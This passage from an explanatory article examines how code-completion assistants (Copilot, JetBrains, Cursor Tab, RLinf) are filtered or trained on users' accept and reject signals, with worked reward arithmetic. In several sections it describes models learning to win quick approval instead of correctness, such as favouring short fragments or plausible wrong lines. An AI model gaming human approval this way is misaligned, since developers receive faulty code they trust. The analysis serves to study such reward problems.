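Faulty code can also last. The faulty age check from the first section would stay in place for years in a shop that only adults in their thirties visit. Two sets of code can therefore survive equally well and still differ in quality. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), a study of 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, reports such a difference between agent and human code. Later commits changed both at about the same overall rate, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts,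 was 46% higher for agent code. Automated scanners also found that agent contributions introduced more security weaknesses and more dependencies with known vulnerabilities when merged than human contributions did.

The finding about corrective changes is disputed. Rahman and his colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and found that the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. Xia and Miller classified commits mainly with rules about file types and words in commit messages, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits. The two teams also studied different projects over different periods, so each result could hold for its own sample. The security finding doesn't depend on commit labels, though a scanner's warning doesn't always indicate a real flaw.

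Projects that merged more changes without review also did more maintenance on agent code relative to human code, roughly 6% more for each increase of ten percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways. But it fits the other experiments, in which acceptance was weaker evidence of the code's quality when nobody had looked closely at it.

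### What acceptance would teach in each case

As the age check showed, training on acceptance favours correct code only to the extent that people accept it more often than faulty code. If an accepted patch scores +1 and a refused one −1, the human patches would average 0.36, since METR's maintainers accepted 68% of them. The maintainers approved patches that had failed the tests on only one issue in 27, so those patches would average about −0.93 if each issue counts as one patch, a difference of about 1.3. In the age check, people accepted the faulty line about 90% of the time and the correct one nearly 100%, which gives averages of 0.8 and 1.0, a difference of only 0.2. Training on hurried acceptance would therefore favour correct code much less strongly, and chance or habit could more easily outweigh the difference.

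The table below gives evidence for each case and what the model would learn from it.

| | The code is correct | The code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People accept it | Maintainers in METR's experiment accepted about two-thirds of the human patches. The model becomes more likely to write such code, which is what the company wants. | Xia and Miller found more security weaknesses in merged agent code than in merged human code. The model becomes more likely to repeat the fault, especially where a quick reader would miss it. |
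| People refuse it | The same maintainers refused about 15 of 47 human patches that their projects had once merged, and turned down some AI patches over style. The model becomes less likely to write code that works, though it may also pick up the project's conventions. | On 26 of 27 issues, the maintainers found no valid patch among those that had failed the tests. The model becomes less likely to write such code, but the reward doesn't indicate which part was wrong. |

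## Filters that predict acceptance: GitHub Copilot and JetBrains

When a developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, that is fairly good evidence that they wanted one at that moment, but weak evidence that the code is correct. GitHub and JetBrains have both added filters that hide low-scoring suggestions, and reported higher acceptance rates afterwards. Part of any such rise comes from hiding suggestions that developers would have refused, which raises the rate even if the remaining suggestions are no better.

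### Copilot's contextual filter

In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered Copilot's VS Code extension. His *Copilot Internals* describes a score that the extension calculated before it asked the language model for an inline completion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request.

The score came from a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Copilot's version had 11 inputs, and GitHub shipped the weights inside the extension, where anyone could read them. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights in the June 2022 version. Nine of the inputs describe the file and the text around the cursor, such as the programming language and the last character typed. An opening parenthesis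 raised the score and a closing one lowered it, so with the other inputs unchanged, the predicted odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis than after a closing one.

The other two inputs were whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion and how long ago that was. A previous acceptance multiplied the predicted odds of acceptance by 2.7, so a position in the code that scored 10% after a rejection, too low for a suggestion, would have scored 23% after an acceptance. The weight on elapsed time was negative, so the longer a developer went without a suggestion after rejecting one, the less likely they were to see another.

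The extension contained the weights but not the training data, so nobody outside GitHub knows what the company trained the score to predict. Acceptance is the obvious candidate. De Moor and colleagues list the outcome of the last suggestion as the "previous filter label", which suggests acceptance but doesn't confirm it.

GitHub (2023) reported that a small model of this kind reduced "unwanted suggestions", a term it didn't define, by 4.5% and raised the acceptance rate. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reports that a later version, which filtered finished suggestions as well as requests, raised the acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms, for example from 27% to 28.6%. Neither announcement gives the number of users or the effect on the total amount of code they accepted.

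### When a suggestion is worth the interruption

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion saves the developer time. Showing one costs the time to check it, plus any time spent waiting for it. If the developer accepts it, he or she saves the difference between writing the code by hand and editing the suggestion. The editor should therefore stay silent when the probability of acceptance is below

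(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write by hand − time to edit the accepted suggestion).

Suppose that checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 20, editing the accepted version takes 4, and there is no wait. The threshold is then a 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, chance of acceptance. At a 10% chance, showing the suggestion would take the developer 2.4 seconds longer on average than not showing it. The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion is no help, although Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes is.

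They couldn't apply the formula directly, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. Instead, they estimated the probability that a user would accept each suggestion and hid those below a cut-off. Their data came from 535 people at Microsoft who used Copilot to write Python for two weeks and consented to the use of their records. Copilot showed these users 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about one in five.

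The method has two stages, so that Copilot doesn't generate text that nobody will see:

- Before Copilot generates anything, a model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session, including the developer's last five actions. If the estimate is clearly high or clearly low, it settles the matter. After 30 refusals in a row, for example, Copilot can skip the request.
- If the estimate is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion, and another model scores it with the suggested text as an additional input.

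Both models consist of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, the model that had the suggested text ranked the accepted one higher 78% of the time. The model without the text did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful inputs were the length of the suggestion and Copilot's confidence in it. At the company that Jiang and colleagues studied, length made no significant difference and developers' habits predicted most decisions, so a filter that works for one assistant may not work for another.

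Usage records also don't show what the developer is doing between keystrokes. Mozannar and colleagues reused data from their earlier study, in which 21 people had labelled their own activity. A model trained on both the usage data and those labels predicted developers' responses correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without the labels.

### How hiding suggestions raises the rate

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on old records, by asking which suggestions it would have hidden and what the developers had done with them. A cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which developers had rejected 94.7%, and would have avoided generating 12.9%. A stricter setting, which always generated the suggestion first, would have hidden 52.9%, of which developers had rejected 91.3%. Here is what those settings do to 1,000 suggestions, starting from the 22.5% acceptance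 rate in the test data:

| | No filter | Cautious | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Rejected | 775 | 535 | 292 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

Every suggestion in the last column was also in the first, with the same text. Under the strict setting, developers lose 46 suggestions they would have accepted, about one in five, and are spared 483 they would have refused. That may well be a good trade, depending on how long the refused suggestions would have delayed them, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

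The paper itself gives 45.6% for the strict setting. Its formula subtracts only about 10 lost acceptances per 1,000 suggestions, but 8.7% of the 529 hidden suggestions is 46. Mozannar and colleagues expected their figure to be too high anyway, and they warn that acceptance rate stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also write that GitHub put a minimal version of the method into Copilot after they presented their work to the company.

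The same arithmetic limits how far hiding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate on its own. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* reports on a VS Code plugin that predicted acceptance from typing speed, file navigation and editing activity, without reading any code. Over four months, acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while the filter suppressed 35% of calls to the language model. A filter that suppressed 35 calls in 100 without losing any acceptances would raise the rate only to 28.3% (18.4 out of 65). If the suppressed calls would have led to suggestions as often as the others, something else must have changed too. The plugin may have had different users, or users may have paid more attention to suggestions once there were fewer of them.

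### JetBrains' trigger and filter models

JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) reported that users were accepting a larger share of suggestions and cancelling fewer, although the company had not retrained the model that writes the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) describes how JetBrains filters completions. JetBrains showed users only 31% of the completions it generated, and users accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated.

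The trigger model runs before the editor requests a completion and cancels the request if the score is low. The filter model runs after the completion comes back and hides it if the score is low. Both use the same general kind of decision trees as the Microsoft study. Completions that users accept are positive examples, and those they ignore or reject are negative ones. The trigger model has 120 inputs, such as typing speed, all available before the request. The filter model has a few hundred more, about the completion itself, the surrounding code that the editor collected and the way the language model ran.

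The team also tested a larger model that read the code directly, using records from 98 users. At some settings it could cancel more requests than the trees while losing less completed code, but it didn't improve the acceptance rate as much. JetBrains has not put it into the product, partly because it could be too slow on some users' machines and might reveal private code from its training data.

JetBrains then ran A/B tests on live users. Its main measure was the share of written characters that came from completion. The cancel rate is the share of displayed completions that users deliberately dismissed, such as by pressing Escape or clicking elsewhere. All changes in the table are relative, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

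| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Completions generated | Not given | Not given | Not given | −13.8% |
| Share of code from completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |

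With the filter, the acceptance rate rose by 33–48%, while the share of code written by completion fell by 10–14%. Each of those falls could be due to chance because so few users took part. But the share fell in every case, and the team's tests on old records had also predicted a loss, so de Moor and colleagues attribute it to the filter. The trigger test had more than ten times as many users, and its smaller fall of 2.4% was statistically significant.

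The Kotlin figures give a rough idea of how much the filter hid. Suppose developers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. A 47.6% rise takes the acceptance rate to about 44%. If the share of completed code fell by 13.9% because people accepted fewer suggestions of the same length, they now accept about 26 instead of 30. For 26 to be 44% of the suggestions shown, the editor must show about 58 and hide the other 42, including four that developers would have accepted.

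Some of the improvement may be real, because the filter group also had fixed rules hiding code that wouldn't compile. Those rules would not hide the age check from the first section, since `return age > 18` compiles.

### Hidden suggestions have no label

A filter learns from how users respond to the suggestions they see. If users reject most completions inside comments, for example, the filter learns to hide them. If the company then improves its language model so that it writes good comments, the filter still hides them. Nobody can accept one, so the training data for the next version of the filter contains no evidence that the comments have improved.

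JetBrains therefore had to switch its existing models off for some users to collect training data for new ones. Without the filter, the product became noticeably worse for those users, so the company kept the exercise small. This left the filter model with much less data than the trigger model, which may explain why letting the trigger model block more completions worked better for some languages and settings, even though the filter model has more information. JetBrains also left the filter on for both groups in the trigger test, to avoid making the product worse. An existing filter probably affected the Microsoft study's data as well, since its records came from around August 2022, when Copilot already had the 15% cut-off.

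The Delft researchers used a label that depends less on which completions the editor shows. Their plugin let developers request a completion with a keyboard shortcut, and they counted every such request as a positive example, even if the developer rejected the completion, because they reasoned that asking shows the developer wanted help. For two weeks, they randomly assigned a filter, or none, to each coding session of 34 developers. Without a filter, developers accepted 1.42% of completions. A logistic regression with inputs modelled on Copilot's filtered out 29% of requests, and acceptance fell to 0.62%. The best of the researchers' own models filtered out 34%, and acceptance was 1.44%.

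Hiding suggestions at random would also have left the rate about the same, so even the best model was no better than chance at removing suggestions people would refuse. This is only weak evidence about Copilot's own filter, because the researchers retrained the weights on their own data and the 0.62% represents only about 50 acceptances. But it suggests that a filter trained to predict when people want help won't necessarily raise acceptance.

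### Hiding one suggestion changes the next

Estimates from old records assume that hiding a suggestion leaves everything else in the session as it was. JetBrains' trigger test showed otherwise. The company set the trigger model to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. (The paper's table marks this fall as significant, while its text calls it not significant.)

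At a 20% block rate, 100 occasions for a completion would have produced 80 requests if developers had worked exactly as before. The actual number was about 86, which implies about 108 occasions. A likely reason is that developers who see no suggestion type by hand the lines they might otherwise have accepted, and every pause is another occasion for a request. The 1,000 suggestions in the Microsoft calculation would have shifted in the same way, so its results are only approximate.

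This dependence also affects how to judge an A/B test. One user may produce hundreds of events, each influenced by the ones before, so treating them as independent would make chance differences look significant. JetBrains instead calculated significance by resampling whole users, which is one reason that large changes in the filter tests were not statistically significant.

### Using the same prediction to choose a suggestion

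A model that predicts acceptance can also rank candidate suggestions, so that the editor shows the one with the highest score. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short fragments, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion. They tested this on 164 short Python problems with known correct solutions. For each problem, the candidates were the solution cut off after each token (a word or part of a word), up to the complete text. An ideal ranking would put the complete solution first.

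When the model had only the description of the problem, the cut-off points it rated highest were spread almost evenly from beginning to end. When it also had the first line or more of the solution, its highest-rated cut-off fell in the first fifth of the text for over 60 of the problems, and right after the first token for at least 40 of them. In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues had warned that a company could raise acceptance by cutting suggestions in half. This model, trained only on accept and reject records, rated much shorter pieces highest with no instruction to prefer them.

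The scoring model learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so if those were mostly short, some of the bias came from Copilot. The researchers also didn't retrain the language model on these scores, so the experiment doesn't show what the language model would learn to write from them. JetBrains' team thinks a separate trigger model may become unnecessary if the completion model learns when not to make a suggestion, as Cursor's does.

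## Cursor Tab: reinforcement learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and tries to predict the next edit. In September 2025, Cursor announced that it had trained Tab directly on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. A separate filter like Copilot's would also have raised the acceptance rate, but Jain says Cursor wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code and to stop it producing bad suggestions in the first place.

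Tab also had to learn when to make no suggestion. Sometimes the code doesn't indicate what the developer will do next, so even a perfect model could only guess.

### A reward that sets a threshold

Jain illustrates the method with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

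0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the average reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better.

Other pairs of rewards work the same way. If an acceptance earns A and a rejection costs B, the average is A × p − B × (1 − p), which is positive when

p > B ÷ (A + B)

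The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. Rewards of 1 and −1 give 50%, which would make the assistant suggest code much less often. To set a threshold of t, a company can give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

The previous section's example of time saved gives the same rewards. Checking a suggestion took 4 seconds and accepting it saved 16 seconds of writing, so an acceptance gained the developer 12 seconds and a rejection lost 4. Dividing both by 16 gives 0.75 and −0.25. The reward therefore measures time saved only if every accepted suggestion saves about the same amount. An accepted line with a bug that takes an hour to find still gets a reward of 0.75.

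The threshold is a minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, although Jain writes that the policy "targets a particular accept rate". If Tab shows three suggestions with 30%, 50% and 70% chances of acceptance, all three pass the threshold, and the expected overall acceptance rate is 50%.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and the company hasn't published it. Jain says only that it accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there.

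Size matters because the simple reward would favor cutting suggestions into pieces, which GitHub's researchers warned about in 2022. A suggestion that 27% of users accept earns 0.02 on average. If Tab offers it in two halves, the first half also earns 0.02. The 27% who accept it then see the second half, and if they all accept that too, it adds about 0.20, for a total of about 0.22, or eleven times the reward for the same code. Counting size could remove that incentive, but it could also encourage padding. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026), which rewards a model for matching existing code, warns that extra lines can earn spurious reward and includes a length-based reward for that reason.

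Jumps raise a similar difficulty. Moving the cursor writes no code, so a jump is useful only if the developer accepts a suggestion after it. If the reward gives the jump too little credit for that acceptance, Tab will learn not to offer jumps. If it gives too much, Tab could get more reward by moving developers around the file for trivial edits.

### How a keypress changes the weights

Training uses the reward through a result called the policy gradient theorem:

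∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

- s is the situation, meaning the state of the user's code when the request arrives.
- a is the action, which is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights chooses a in situation s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action.
- J(θ) is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest.
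- E is an average over the situations users are in and the actions the model chooses there.

For each suggestion, the training program calculates the change to the weights that would make the suggestion more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. An acceptance moves the weights in that direction with a strength of 0.75, while a rejection moves them the opposite way with a strength of 0.25. Silence has a reward of 0, so it doesn't move them. The model learns to be silent indirectly. Rejections make its suggestions less probable, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other options, including silence, become more probable.

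The logarithm is there because Cursor sees the user's response only to the suggestion it showed. The average reward in a situation is the sum, over all possible suggestions, of probability times reward. Cursor can't calculate that sum without the rewards for the suggestions it didn't show. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the gradient of the sum turns it into an average over the suggestions the model makes, which Cursor can estimate from its usage records.

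Suppose that in some situation Tab proposes line A 60% of the time, line B 30% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. Users accept 30% of A suggestions and 60% of B suggestions, so under Jain's reward A earns 0.05 on average and B earns 0.35. In a toy model with one adjustable score for each of the three options, one average update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about 58%, 32% and 10%. After six updates, B is more likely than A, at 47% against 44%. A smaller step size would make this slower without changing the direction. A becomes less likely even though its reward is positive, because B's is higher.

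A real suggestion consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods without a second model to estimate the value of each token give the same reward to every token in the output. Jain's formula likewise has one reward for the whole suggestion. If a user accepts five lines with a faulty comparison in the third, the update makes the faulty comparison more probable along with the rest of the suggestion.

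### Why old data won't do

The formula averages over actions that the current model chooses. Once an update changes the weights, Cursor's existing records come from a slightly different model. In the example above, line A makes up 60% of the original records, but after six updates the model proposes it only 44% of the time.

Lambert describes a standard correction, which weights each old record by the action's new probability divided by its old one. A record of line A would then count about 0.73 times and a record of line B about 1.56 times. This works while the two models are similar. But if a suggestion's probability had risen from 1% to 20%, each old record of it would count twenty times, even one created by an accidental Tab press. If the old model never made a suggestion, there are no records of it to reweight. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, limits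 how much these ratios can affect an update, which keeps the new model close to the one that produced the data.

Cursor's solution is to release the new model and collect new records. At 400 million requests a day, a round of one and a half to two hours covers 25 to 33 million requests. Many of these don't lead to a suggestion, and Cursor may not train on every user's data.

The training needs a lot of data because single responses are noisy. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.05, but each response gives either 0.75 if the user accepts or −0.25 if they reject. Averaging about 340 responses would reduce the typical error to 0.025, which is still half the average reward. Exactly the same situation rarely occurs 340 times, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. In a later post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues write that live training is noisy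 and needs large batches even with fresh data. They add that stale data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

The formula also assumes that the model doesn't affect the situations users are in. JetBrains' trigger test suggests that it does, since developers who saw fewer completions created more opportunities for them. An accepted suggestion also changes the code that Tab receives in its next request. The part of Cursor's reward that deals with jumps may account for some of this, but nobody outside the company can check.

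### Fewer suggestions and about as many acceptances

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.011). Because Cursor rounded both figures, the true increase could be between almost nothing and about 2%.

Most of the change was therefore in the suggestions that users refused. Cursor hasn't published the acceptance rate itself, but suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them:

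| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Refused | 700 | 487 |

If each refused suggestion takes four seconds to check, the developer saves about 14 minutes per 1,000 of the old model's suggestions. That could be a real improvement, but the saving would be much smaller if developers ignore most bad suggestions without reading them.

The result is better than filtering alone would normally achieve. Even a perfect filter, which hid 21% of the old suggestions and only ones users would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. Real filters also hide some suggestions that people want. Applied to old Copilot records, the cautious setting in Microsoft's study hid 25% of suggestions and lost about 6% of the acceptances. So Tab probably also became better at choosing what to suggest, or where. But other changes to the model could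 account for some of the gain, and Jain doesn't say how Cursor compared the two versions or how many users took part.

Accepted suggestions could also have become shorter, in which case users might have accepted less code overall. Jain gives no figures for how much accepted code users kept, whether it worked or whether developers finished their tasks sooner. In the evidence from 2022, developers often refused suggestions simply because they were busy typing, so it doesn't support his claim that a low acceptance rate means Tab is showing too many "incorrect" suggestions.

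Cursor has given little more detail since. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the technique had been "highly effective" for Tab, but gave no new numbers. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, the company is still training Tab and the 2025 post "wasn't the final stop", but it doesn't write a post for every step.

### When a wrong suggestion earns more

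The calculation for lines A and B didn't depend on whether either line worked. Suppose a program has to read a number from a settings file, and the number may be missing. Line A is the start of a five-line suggestion that handles the missing number correctly. Developers accept it 30% of the time because it is long and unexpected. Line B is a one-line suggestion that crashes when the number is missing. Developers accept it 60% of the time because it looks like what they had in mind. The wrong suggestion has an average reward of 0.35 and the correct one 0.05, so training moves the model towards the wrong one.

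A stricter threshold doesn't help. With rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, which set the threshold at 40%, the wrong suggestion averages a reward of 0.20 and the correct one −0.10. Training would still favor the wrong suggestion, and would now also favor showing nothing over showing the correct one.

The gap closes if enough developers notice the mistake before they press Tab. The table starts from the 60% who would accept the wrong suggestion without checking, and shows how the gap changes as more of them catch the mistake.

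| Share of would-be acceptors who notice the fault | Acceptance rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 45% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.05 |
| 58% | 25% | 0.00 |
| 75% | 15% | −0.10 |

When half of them notice, the two suggestions earn the same. When more than about 58% notice, the model earns more by showing nothing than by showing the wrong line. If careful reading also led more people to accept the correct suggestion, that suggestion would start to earn more than the wrong one before half of them noticed.

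The simple reward depends only on whether the user accepted, so it doesn't change if the user notices the fault after pressing Tab. Cursor could count an acceptance as a rejection if the user undid it within some time limit. Half of the people who would have accepted the wrong line would still have to catch it for the two rewards to match, but they could do so before or after pressing Tab. Many would probably do it afterwards, since the programmers whom Mozannar and colleagues watched sometimes accepted code to read it properly. The time limit would have to be short, though, or Cursor couldn't complete a round of training in two hours.

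These acceptance rates are invented, and they describe an unfavourable case. In the age check, users accept the correct line slightly more often than the faulty one, so training slowly favours the correct one. The danger is greatest where correct code is longer or less familiar than a plausible mistake. To find out how common such cases are, Cursor would have to test a sample of Tab's suggestions and compare acceptance rates for those that worked and those that didn't. It has the acceptance records, but the testing would be laborious because many suggestions are fragments that don't run on their own.

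### The RLinf reproduction

In October 2025, RLinf rebuilt Cursor's training loop with Continue, an open-source coding plugin for VS Code. Continue gives the language model the code before and after the text cursor, and the model writes what goes between. Continue didn't originally report how users responded to suggestions, so the RLinf team added this, counting a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds.

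That limit favours suggestions that people accept quickly, whether because they are easy to judge or because people don't judge them at all.

The rest of the design follows Cursor's cycle. After training, an A/B test compares acceptance rates, and the new model goes into general use if its rate is higher. This test uses the same signal as the training, so a model that had become better at getting quick approval would pass even if its code had become worse.

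RLinf also needed a training method that works with a single response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, compares several outputs for the same input, but a user in an editor normally sees one suggestion and responds once. RLinf therefore used PPO without the extra model that usually estimates how good a situation is, and put the observed reward straight into the update. This makes the updates noisier, so the team relied on PPO's limit on each update to keep training stable. It also used a very small step size, because larger steps could make the model forget what it already knew.

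RLinf didn't have enough real users, so its published results rely on a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored each completion from 0 to 10. The data was about 4,000 Python examples, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the average test score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.532 to 6.897. A 32-billion-weight model from the same family scored 6.545 without this training.

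That is a large gain, but it mostly shows that a small model can learn to get higher scores from a particular judge. RLinf reports no test in which the completed code had to run. DeepSeek-V3.1 can also read a whole completion and grade it on a scale, but a real user gives a single yes or no, often while busy with something else. The experiment shows that the software works, but it is much weaker evidence for Cursor's claim that training on real users' keypresses improves a completion model.

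Most published research on training completion models with reinforcement learning doesn't use feedback from users. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, explains that completions are often fragments that can't be run, so researchers usually base the reward on existing code. IRCoCo trains a second model to predict how similar a completion will be to the original code. RLCoder rewards a system for finding context that makes the original code easier to predict. These rewards don't depend on a hurried reader's approval, but they can penalise a correct completion for differing from what the original programmer wrote.

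### Whose keypresses Cursor may use

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. When the setting is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and "editor actions" and use them to train its models. These actions presumably include accepting or rejecting a Tab suggestion.

The privacy policy, by contrast, rules out training on users' inputs or on Cursor's suggestions, with exceptions that include the user's explicit agreement. This is the policy as of 1 October 2026, quoted in *Inputs Not Used for Model Training*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Cursor probably treats turning Privacy Mode off as explicit agreement, but the two documents give different impressions of what happens by default.

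Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* says that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. Individual users can turn it on in the settings. Cursor's *Security* page reports that more than half of all users have it on. According to the same page, Cursor runs two nearly identical copies of each service, including the one for Tab, so that requests from users with Privacy Mode on go to separate servers. Cursor treats requests without a marker for the setting as private.

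Cursor therefore trains Tab on a minority of its users, probably including few who work in company teams, but the resulting model is the default for everyone. GitHub's 2022 data showed that acceptance rates varied with working habits and programming language, so a suggestion that hobbyists tend to accept may not suit a team with strict conventions. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) creates a similar imbalance by exempting Business and Enterprise customers from training.

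When a user deletes an account, Cursor says it removes the data within 30 days and won't use it for future models, but it doesn't immediately retrain existing ones. The terms have also changed since the Tab post. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a July update that added SpaceXAI to the model providers whose data policies users should read. The update also removed a promise not to share certain data with model providers for accounts created before 15 October 2025. SpaceX has since bought Cursor. The version of the terms dated 3 September 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, still allows training when Privacy Mode is off.

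## Augment Code and Tencent: training on developers' own edits

When a developer presses Escape to reject the suggestion `return age > 18`, the company learns only that the developer didn't want that line. Training on the rejection makes the line less probable without favouring any particular alternative. If the developer accepts the line and then changes it to `return age >= 18`, the company also learns what they wanted instead, but a simple accept-or-reject reward ignores the edit.

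Augment Code and Tencent have both described training on developers' own edits. Augment Code, which sells a coding assistant, published a short post in 2024 that leaves out most of the method. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, published a much fuller account in 2026.

### A target, a preference or a cost

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit supports three kinds of training:

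- As a target, the edited text is what the model should have written, which suits supervised fine-tuning.
- As a preference, the edit shows only that the user liked the new text better than the old, and training widens the gap in probability between them.
- As a cost, the edit distance shows how much work the model left for the user, and reinforcement learning tries to reduce it.

The argument for the target is that people edit to finish their own work, so they have a reason to get it right and nobody has to pay them. But they often stop when the text is good enough. Misra and colleagues represent this with γ, the smallest chance that a user turns whatever the model wrote into the best answer. Under their assumptions, the gap between users' final texts and the ideal is at most 1 − γ times the gap for the model's own texts. If γ is 0.1, up to 90% of the gap remains, and collecting more edits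 of the same model's output doesn't remove it.

Suppose the model always proposes `>` for the age check, and 10 developers in 100 correct it to `>=` before moving on. The training targets are then 90 copies of `>` and 10 of `>=`. Fine-tuning imitates those proportions, so the model still gives `>` a probability of about 90%. If the assistant picks suggestions in proportion to their probabilities and the company repeats the process, that probability falls to 81%, then 73%, and below half after seven rounds. If the assistant always shows the most probable text, it shows `>` every time and the probability stays at 90%.

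Treating the edit as a preference avoids this. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the following quantity for each record:

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

Here x is the situation, y is the model's text and y′ is the user's edited version. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method reacts. If the user changed nothing, y and y′ are the same, so the two terms cancel and the record has no effect. The 90 developers who missed the mistake therefore don't affect training, and the 10 corrections all push the model towards `>=`. However, the method needs edits of many different answers, because otherwise it provides little information about answers the old model never gave.

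Edit cost is the crudest of the three for code. Correcting the age check takes one character, while renaming a variable to suit the project's style may take dozens, so the bug fix would count for less than the rename. Misra and colleagues expect learning from edit cost to work best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already gives good answers some of the time. The method was hard to implement, so they did not test it.

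They compared the other two with a language model acting as the user. This simulated user edited summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "question answering style". A strong user applied the whole list at once, and a weak user applied only part of it each time. After training on 10,000 to 20,000 of these edits, each model wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance relative to the length of the model's text, so lower is better.

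| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Target and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, learning from targets helped a lot when the user made complete edits and hardly at all when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO was better with partial edits but made summaries worse with complete ones, possibly because the resulting models tended to repeat themselves. Combining the two methods was much better on summaries, but on emails with a weak user it was no better than no training. The experiment used no code and no human users, so it supports the general argument more than any particular choice for a coding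 assistant.

A richer signal doesn't always train a better model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used logs of people talking to chatbots to test whether it helped to use the content of a user's complaint (that they wanted clarification, for example) as well as the fact that they complained. Using the content helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones.

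### What developers do to code they have accepted

The value of edits as training data depends on what developers change. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed accepted completions through later versions of the file, using a VS Code extension that saved a copy whenever the developer paused for a second. They collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, who had opted in to sharing their code. The completions came from 20 models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

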